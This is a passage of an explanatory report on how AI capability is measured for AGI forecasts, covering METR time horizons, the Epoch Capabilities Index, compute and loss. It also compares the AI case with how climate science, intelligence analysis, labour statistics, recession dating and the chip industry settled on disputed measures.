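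Joining these short records end to end doesn't produce a trend. If the best model scores 90 per cent on the old test in December and 10 per cent on its replacement in January, the 80-point drop only reflects the difference between the tests. Each test also fails to distinguish between models that are all too weak or all too strong for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older set of pronoun puzzles.

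Low scores at a benchmark's launch can also be misleading, because they can result partly from how its makers chose the questions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the makers of some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, selected questions that the best models of the time got wrong.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Kwa and colleagues, at METR, rate each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. This gives easy and hard tasks a common unit that doesn't depend on any AI model. Their 170 tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

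The method has three steps:

1. Experienced professionals attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the length of 21 tasks that it had no human times for.
2. An AI system attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.

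The curve is

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each system. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so h is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success.

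The 50 per cent horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Across the models in between, it doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster. The AI's chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task.

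The trend has probably sped up since the first paper. Models from 2024 alone already gave a doubling time of 143 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's analysis of METR's revised figures from January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Press reports sometimes confuse the original and recent rates. For instance, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart.

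### How the success rate moves a date

A forecaster who uses time horizons must choose a success rate, and that choice alone can move a forecast by more than a year. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") gives Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. These numbers illustrate the difference, but they may belong to another model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the older Claude Opus 4.6. An 80 per cent horizon of 70 minutes would also put Astra well behind the Mythos preview, which METR measured at over 3 hours in the spring.

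The distance between the two horizons, in doublings, is

log₂(720 minutes / 70 minutes) ≈ 3.4.

If horizons double every four months, the 80 per cent horizon reaches any given length about 13 months after the 50 per cent horizon does. If they double every seven months, the delay is nearly two years. The gap was smaller for the models in the original paper, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, or 2 to 2.6 doublings. Both horizons had almost the same doubling time, so the choice of success rate mainly affected the date at which models reached a given length.

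Many jobs require far better than 80 per cent reliability. If the curve through the two illustrative points still held at 99 per cent, the horizon at that level would be about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Limits of the time horizon

METR's tasks can saturate like other benchmarks. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks, and the longest tasks were few and the human times for them were often guesses. In May 2026 METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

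The result also depends on whose work is timed. In a small experiment with changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers (2.3 to 4.2 doublings). The AI systems did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

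Forecasting when AI will reach a given time horizon requires both the current horizon and its growth rate. Using a different set of tasks can change the estimated horizon while leaving the growth rate much the same. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, with a language model estimating how long each would take a human. It finds a doubling time of 4.8 months but puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate. Kwa and colleagues likewise have more confidence in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any one model.

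*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. The best model's horizon on 1 September 2026 was estimated from benchmark scores at 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which would be about 12 minutes. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, which would take more than two years if the horizon doubled every four months.

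Some of that gap may come from impossible requests. If 15 per cent of staff requests are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, whereas METR can remove broken tasks from its set. But METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Extrapolating from clean tasks will probably give too early a date for automating ordinary jobs, even if the trend in the tests continues.

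### Linking benchmarks statistically

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, start from existing benchmark scores and need no human times. Their model gives each AI system one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, for difficulty and slope:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. When the slope is steep, scores rise from nearly zero to nearly 100 per cent over a small range of capability.

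The method can compare two systems that never took the same test, provided that other systems link the tests. Suppose there are three systems and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and that the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 73 per cent | Not tested | 1 |
| Second system | 88 per cent | 27 per cent | 2 |
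| Third system | Not tested | 50 per cent | 3 |

The scores on the easy benchmark put the first system at 1 and the second at 2. The second system scores 27 per cent on the hard benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. The third system scores 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3. With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

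The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

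These numbers mean little on their own, so the team also related them to METR's measurements:

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives 108 minutes for o3, very close to METR's 110. It gives about 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Small differences in capability have a large effect on the time horizon, which doubles with an increase of only 0.2 units.

The formula also shows why it is hard to say whether AI progress is "exponential". The same progress is a straight line in capability units and an exponential curve in hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, so a measure can show which model is better but not by how much. If that is right, claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down depend partly on the scale. A forecast date depends on it less, because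 a forecaster who extends the straight line to a threshold in capability units gets the same date as one who extends the exponential curve to the equivalent threshold in hours.

Epoch AI publishes regularly updated scores from this method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different numerical scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number hides such differences.

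The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the weight the method gives its questions, without changing them. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and it includes scores that different testers obtained with different harnesses. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A separate Epoch AI analysis found acceleration in three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models to improve. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

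### When the scale changes

Any scale that lasts for years will need new tasks. Its maintainers then have to show how much of a change in scores comes from better AI and how much from the new tasks.

In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, adding longer ones and dropping some flawed ones, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Comparing the same models on both versions shows how much the change in tasks alone moves the scores. If every re-estimated model scored 30 per cent higher on the new version, for instance, a forecaster would know not to count that 30 per cent as progress.

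METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so to get a trend back to 2019, METR (2026) combined the old estimates for those models with new ones for later models. This gave a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old version gave over that period. The match is reassuring about the long-run trend, but any difference in level between the versions falls at the point where the two sets of estimates meet. A 30 per cent difference there hardly matters over six years, but between two models released a few months apart, it could look like six weeks of extra progress at four months per doubling.

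The new version was still short of human times, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI tests. METR's staff didn't consider any of those designs useful. Tasks like this make the scale more relevant to AI research, but they also change what it measures, so horizons from the new set may not be comparable with earlier ones, even if the unit is still hours.

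Every new score added to the Epoch Capabilities Index can slightly change its estimates for old models. A forecast that the index will pass 175 by some date should therefore specify which version of the index will be used to judge it. Otherwise, a later revision could change whether the forecast comes true, even without any new AI.

### Training compute

Forecasters can also measure what goes into a model instead of what it can do. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, never saturates, and its units are all the same size. It grows with spending and better chips, which are easier to project than test scores. Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast used it for these reasons.

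Its weakness is that a given amount of compute buys more capability each year. Ho and colleagues describe this with

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the training compute, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated that k was about 0.168 and that b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

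e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. This is very uncertain, because k came from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other estimates of about three to four times a year.

Training efficiency may not improve at a single rate across model sizes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Measuring progress only on small models would miss most of the technique's value.

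In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and completed tasks. A reply pointed out that the strongest Claude models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs") reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish considers compute a poorer guide to the frontier than outsiders expect, because better algorithms have produced much of the recent gain.

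Anthropic now recommends that regulators lower their compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. A forecaster who defines AGI by a compute threshold would also have to keep lowering it.

Pretraining loss is closer to capability than compute is. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use it to set common limits on development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research") reproduces some of the figures, with scores on a capability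 index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but were 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scored below o1 and o3. Companies also measure loss on their own data and in their own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. Loss therefore can't serve as a common scale unless companies agree on a shared text for measuring it.

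### Choosing the point that counts as AGI

None of these scales has a point that researchers agree is AGI. Ho and colleagues' trend reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028, but nobody can say from the number which jobs such a system could do. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They were forecasting the automation of many month-long software tasks, a much narrower event than AGI. *METR Time Horizons* uses the trend to forecast AGI, with a median of three years, but its author had to judge what AGI requires.

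The AI Futures Project's model makes this choice explicit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But to forecast an automated coder from time horizons, each forecaster has to enter the horizon that such a system would need. That number can change a lot. In the April update, Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one. METR (2026) mentions that one of its researchers made a simplified version of the model, which forecasts the near-full automation of AI research. Going from either model's milestone to AI that can do everyone else's work requires a further argument.

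The table shows how much the required horizon matters. It starts from the illustrative horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes, counts a working year as 2,000 hours, and gives the number of years until the trend reaches each length:

| Horizon required | 50 per cent success, doubling every 4 months | 80 per cent success, doubling every 4 months | 50 per cent success, doubling every 7 months | 80 per cent success, doubling every 7 months |
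|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| One year | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Three years | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The longest wait is more than five times the shortest, although every figure starts from the same measurement of the same system. More data should eventually settle the doubling time, but the required horizon will remain uncertain until an AI reaches it and people can see whether that AI does the job.

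A forecaster who is unsure of the required horizon can spread the probability over several. If w(x) is the probability that x is the horizon required, then

F(t) = Σ w(x) × P(the measured horizon reaches x by time t).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an automated coder requires a one-month horizon, a 30 per cent chance that it requires one year, a 20 per cent chance that it requires three years, and a 20 per cent chance that no horizon on these tasks would be enough. In the first column of the table, the probability of an automated coder is then 30 per cent after two years and 80 per cent after a little over three. It stays at 80 per cent however long the trend continues, because the remaining 20 per cent depends on abilities the tasks don't measure.

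## How other fields agreed on contested indicators

Forecasters can't yet say which time horizon or capability score amounts to AGI. Other fields have had similar trouble defining terms such as "unemployed" and "recession", and several agreed on how to measure or judge such conditions without agreeing on what they really were.

Climate scientists settled on one number, labour statisticians on a family of numbers, and American economists on a judge. The neighbours who argued about rain could use any of these methods. They could forecast the millimetres in the gauge at six o'clock, publish the chances of any rain, of more than a millimetre and of more than ten, or appoint an umpire as judge and forecast whether the umpire will call off play.

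### Warming per doubling of carbon dioxide

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust predictions that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. A full answer required forecasting both the climate and how much fuel people would burn over the next century. Nine scientists met for five days that July and narrowed the question. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, the report by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, explains that the scientists didn't consider themselves competent to predict human society. They took the rise in carbon dioxide as given and estimated only how the climate would respond.

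The quantity they used is now called equilibrium climate sensitivity. It is the rise in average surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate has had time to settle. The group put it near 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C either way. Each doubling adds roughly the same warming, so the eventual rise for any concentration is

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀),

where S is the sensitivity, C₀ the starting concentration and C the new one. A 40 per cent increase is about half a doubling, so if S is 3°C it eventually adds about 1.5°C.

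Separating the two questions protected the 3°C estimate from mistakes about the economy. Charney and colleagues expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4 per cent a year, 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2 per cent, and well into the twenty-second century if it stayed constant. In 2019 the concentration was only about 40 per cent above its nineteenth-century level. Slower growth in emissions made the earliest date wrong but did not affect the 3°C estimate.

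The 1979 estimate has lasted. The latest figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, are a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C (Allan, Arias and colleagues, *Summary for Policymakers*, 2021). The IPCC's previous report gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same as the 1979 range. But the 1979 range was given as a "probable error", which strictly covers the middle half of the possibilities, while the IPCC's "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. If the 1979 group meant the term strictly, it was less confident in that range than the IPCC later was.

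The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* checks the estimate against measurements. Over four decades, carbon dioxide rose by about 21 per cent and temperature by about 0.66°C. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 0.66 / log₂(1.21), or about 2.4°C. The calculation attributes all the warming to carbon dioxide, so warming from other greenhouse gases raises the result. It also assumes the climate has already settled, but the 1979 group expected the oceans to delay warming by decades, and that delay lowers the result. The match is therefore encouraging but only approximate.

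AGI forecasting has no equivalent of this number. Like carbon dioxide, training compute is a physical quantity that forecasters can project separately. But a doubling of carbon dioxide has much the same effect in any decade, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability may be falling sixfold each year. There is also no agreed equivalent of temperature. In response to trevorklee's *The AGI prediction community needs an IPCC report*, a reader wrote that the IPCC had a better-defined question.

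### Shared scenarios

A sensitivity of 3°C doesn't give a temperature for 2100 until someone adds a forecast of emissions. Climate modellers deal with this by running the same scenarios. The 2021 assessment used five, and these are its very likely ranges for warming by the last two decades of the century, relative to 1850–1900:

| Emissions scenario | Warming by 2081–2100 |
|---|---|
| Very low | 1.0 to 1.8°C |
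| Intermediate | 2.1 to 3.5°C |
| Very high | 3.3 to 5.7°C |

Two models run under the same scenario start from the same emissions, so if they disagree, the difference comes from how they represent the climate. Allan and colleagues don't assess how likely each scenario is, so a reader who wants one overall probability has to supply a probability for each scenario.

AGI forecasters also attach conditions to their forecasts, but each group writes its own. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Nobody maintains a common set of assumptions about investment, chip supply and regulation that every group could use in its model. Such a set would also need updating, as the IPCC's climate scenarios have. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* reports that the IPCC's current scenarios are "not directly comparable" with those in its previous assessment.

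The IPCC measures warming levels as twenty-year averages, so one hot year above 1.5°C doesn't mean the world has reached 1.5°C. A question about AI could similarly require a system to succeed repeatedly, rather than count a single lucky run. The IPCC's 2021 summary also explains why its estimate of past warming is higher than the previous report's, attributing about 0.19°C of the increase to further warming and about 0.1°C to better methods and data. When Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder in April 2026, he gave his reasons but didn't say how much each contributed to the shift.

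### Words for probability

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A senior State Department official told him that he and his staff had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

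Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of standard terms. They first tried to assign numbers to eleven phrases, but found the distinctions too fine for the evidence they usually had. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels. They reserved "possible", without a modifier, for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate.

Some colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. Kent also couldn't enforce it, since nobody would tell the director of central intelligence that he couldn't use a phrase. Wark surveyed usage at about the same time in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions. In a later note to Kent's 1964 essay, the editors conceded that his efforts to quantify these judgements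 "did not prevail".

Official standards came after a much larger failure. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to require reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. A directive followed in 2007. Its replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives numerical ranges. The IPCC has its own scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out for its authors. The three tables don't match (all figures are percentages):

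| Approximate term | Kent | IPCC | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99 | 99–100 | 95–99 |
| Very likely | No separate level | 90–100 | 80–95 |
| Likely or probable | 63–87 | 66–100 | 55–80 |
| About even | 40–60 | 33–66 | 45–55 |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40 | 0–33 | 20–45 |
| Very unlikely | No separate level | 0–10 | 5–20 |
| Almost no chance | 2–12 | 0–1 | 1–5 |

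A forecaster who gives AGI a 60 per cent chance by 2040 could call it "likely" under the American directive but only "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale. Kent's table has no term for a 15 per cent chance. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95 per cent chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

Readers don't always use a published table of definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70 per cent, when the official definition was more than 90. Having the table barely helped. Of the people who could consult it, 6 per cent gave a range for "very likely" that fitted the definition, compared with 3 per cent of those who couldn't.

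Printing the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", worked better, cutting the share of best estimates that fell outside the official range from 53 to 41 per cent. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. In all of them, people read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers helped.

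The definitions are also part of the problem. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that redrawing the definitions' boundaries to match ordinary usage raised the share of readers' interpretations that fell within them from 26 to about 40 per cent. Most interpretations still fell outside the new boundaries, which is a good argument for using numbers.

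Most AGI forecasters already give numbers, so they avoid much of the confusion that verbal probabilities cause. Their difficulty is closer to another one that the 2009 paper describes. Readers of a sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt, whatever probability comes with it, whereas Kent's board members all had the same invasion in mind. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define the event as precisely as possible and to use probability terms mainly for unambiguous events.

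Both official standards also separate the probability of an event from the strength of the evidence for that probability. The IPCC rates the evidence on a confidence scale from "very low" to "very high", and Mastrandrea and colleagues say not to read those ratings as probabilities. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An estimate of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2035 could come from a well-tested model or from a guess made during a sixteen-minute survey, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone.

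An intelligence agency soon learns the outcomes of many of its estimates, so it can check whether events it calls "likely" happen between 55 and 80 per cent of the time. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. They want influential AI models to face the same kind of adversarial scrutiny as climate models, intelligence forecasts and economic projections.

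### Six unemployment rates

During the Depression, American researchers published very different counts of the unemployed, partly because they disagreed about whether to count people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Asking who was "willing and able" to work left too much to interpretation, so government statisticians began asking what people had done in a particular week.

The international definition takes the same approach. In 1982 a conference of labour statisticians, convened by the International Labour Organization, agreed to count people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for work and have recently taken steps to find it. Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the reference week counts as employed. Each country can apply these rules in a household survey, and the results are roughly comparable.

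Many people think this definition misses a lot of hardship, since it leaves out anyone who has given up looking and counts a person with one shift a week as employed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics responds by publishing six rates from the same monthly survey. In an imaginary town, 950 people have jobs and 50 meet the official definition of unemployment. The 950 include 40 part-timers who want full-time jobs. Another 20 people are available for work and have looked in the past year but not the past month, and 10 of those say they stopped because they don't think there are jobs for them.

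| Measure | Who counts | Rate in the town |
|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or more (here, 20) | 2.0 per cent |
| U-2 | People who lost a job or finished a temporary one (here, 25) | 2.5 per cent |
| U-3, the official rate | Everyone who meets the official definition | 5.0 per cent |
| U-4 | U-3 plus those who think there are no jobs for them | 5.9 per cent |
| U-5 | U-4 plus the others who looked in the past year | 6.9 per cent |
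| U-6 | U-5 plus part-timers who want full-time work | 10.8 per cent |

If ten of the unemployed now lose hope and stop looking, the official rate falls to 40 / 990, or 4.0 per cent, though nobody has found a job. U-6 still counts them and stays at 10.8 per cent, so someone who reads both rates can see that the official rate fell because people stopped looking.

The six rates haven't ended arguments about the "real" level of unemployment. In October 2009 the official rate (U-3) was about 10 per cent and U-6 about 17, and commentators could quote whichever suited them. But anyone who quotes a rate has to say which one it is, so nobody can mistake a switch from U-3 to U-6 for a sudden loss of jobs. Economists can also forecast the official rate and learn within weeks how accurate their forecasts were.

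Before the bureau switched to a redesigned questionnaire in 1994, it ran the new version alongside the old one for about eighteen months to estimate how much the wording alone would change the rate. METR's re-estimation of 14 models on its revised tasks served the same purpose.

AGI forecasters already have several definitions, but these don't fit together like the six US unemployment rates. Those rates all use the same survey, and from U-3 upwards, each adds a group of people to the one before. Most definitions of AGI don't imply one another, and their forecast dates come from different people answering in different years. No statistical agency measures AGI, either. AGI isn't a physical quantity, but neither is unemployment, so this needn't prevent agreement.

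### A committee that dates recessions

Newspapers often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output. In the United States, most economists instead follow a committee of academics at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit. The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It looks at several monthly series, including incomes, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, but has no fixed formula for combining them.

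This leaves room for judgement in unusual cases. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, not "more than a few", but the committee counted it because the fall was so deep and widespread. In the first half of 2022, published figures showed output falling for two quarters in a row while employment kept growing, and the committee didn't declare a recession.

The members wait until they are unlikely to have to change their minds, so their decisions arrive late:

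| Turning point | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start of recession, March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months |
| End of recession, November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 months |
| Start of recession, December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| End of recession, June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |
| Start of recession, February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months |
| End of recession, April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 months |

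The 2020 recession ended before the committee announced that it had begun. Such dates help researchers test forecasting models against the past, but they come too late to serve as warnings.

The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned would have been a judge of this kind, but a much less open one. The recession committee publishes its members' names, its definition and the data series it uses, and its members have no contract that depends on the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists is closer to the recession committee's approach, because the institute names the judges and gives them a definition.

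The committee has an advantage that no AGI panel could have, because recessions recur. The bureau's list goes back to 1854, so economists can study earlier decisions and predict fairly well how the committee will treat a new downturn.

### The chip industry's roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the most economical number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year. He projected that ten more years of this growth would raise the number from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

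Chipmakers disagreed about how long this could continue and which technology would come next. They also needed to coordinate their suppliers, because a new generation of chips requires new printing machines, chemicals and test equipment, mostly from different companies, and each supplier needs to know years ahead what the others will have ready. In the early 1990s the American industry association began publishing a joint roadmap, and by the end of the decade companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined. The roadmap listed the dimensions and performance that chips would need in each year, up to fifteen years ahead, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

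Progress kept close to the schedule for years, and sometimes ran ahead because each company wanted to reach the next generation before its rivals. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because companies spent billions of dollars making the forecast come true. Moore himself came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The pressure also distorted the measurements. Chip generations were once named after the length of a real feature on the chip. As companies competed on that number, it became a marketing label, and no particular part of a "7 nanometre" chip is 7 nanometres long. The last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016, when only a handful of companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

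AGI forecasting shares some of these conditions. Companies can use the forecasts to raise money and can train models on the tasks that forecasters track. Sarma and colleagues discuss this reflexivity as a limit on current methods. A widely accepted date for AGI could bring the event closer by attracting investment, or delay it by alarming governments. But AI companies have no joint timetable or agreed final product, whereas chipmakers agreed on what a transistor was and could check each generation of chips against the roadmap every two or three years.

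### A number, a family or a judge

| Case | What people agreed on | Do outcomes repeat? | Is it a physical quantity? | Who maintains it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | One number | No, but past climates provide evidence | Yes | The IPCC |
| Intelligence estimates | A scale of words | Yes, many estimates a year | No | A government office |
| Unemployment | A family of numbers | Yes, monthly | No | Statistical agencies |
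| Recessions | A judge | Yes, every few years | No | A private committee |
| Computer chips | A timetable | Yes, each generation | Mostly | Industry associations, until 2016 |
| AGI | Nothing yet | No | Only some inputs, such as compute | Nobody |

A single number is enough when people agree that it matters, even if they disagree about almost everything else. Optimists and pessimists about fossil fuels both needed to know how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. METR's time horizon comes closest to this in AI, but someone who thinks no time horizon on software tasks, however long, would amount to AGI has little reason to care when it reaches a month.

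A family of numbers suits a dispute about where to draw a line, because nobody has to give up a preferred definition. It works best when the definitions are nested. Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and Grace and colleagues' definition are nested, so surveying the same people about both could show how much of the gap between the forecast dates comes from the definition. TED-AI and Karnofsky's transition in society aren't nested, so listing their dates side by side wouldn't reveal much about either.

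A judge can settle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, such as a two-month recession, but people may then disagree about who the judges should be. The recession committee gained acceptance without any legal authority by making a series of decisions that economists could examine. An AGI panel would make its main decision only once for each definition, so it would first have to build a record on smaller questions, such as whether AI could now do all the work of a translator or a tax accountant.

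## Proposals for a shared AGI forecasting standard, and objections

Nobody maintains a standard for AGI forecasts, but people have proposed several. The most modest would standardize how forecasters word their questions, and the most ambitious would produce a consensus report like the IPCC's.

### Standard questions and a table of milestones

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues call for standard question formats and resolution criteria, so that wording distorts the answers less and readers can compare forecasts from different platforms. They also want frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away. Organisers could then see who was accurate and give those people's long-range forecasts more weight, although nobody has worked out how to apply such weights to forecasts of distant events.

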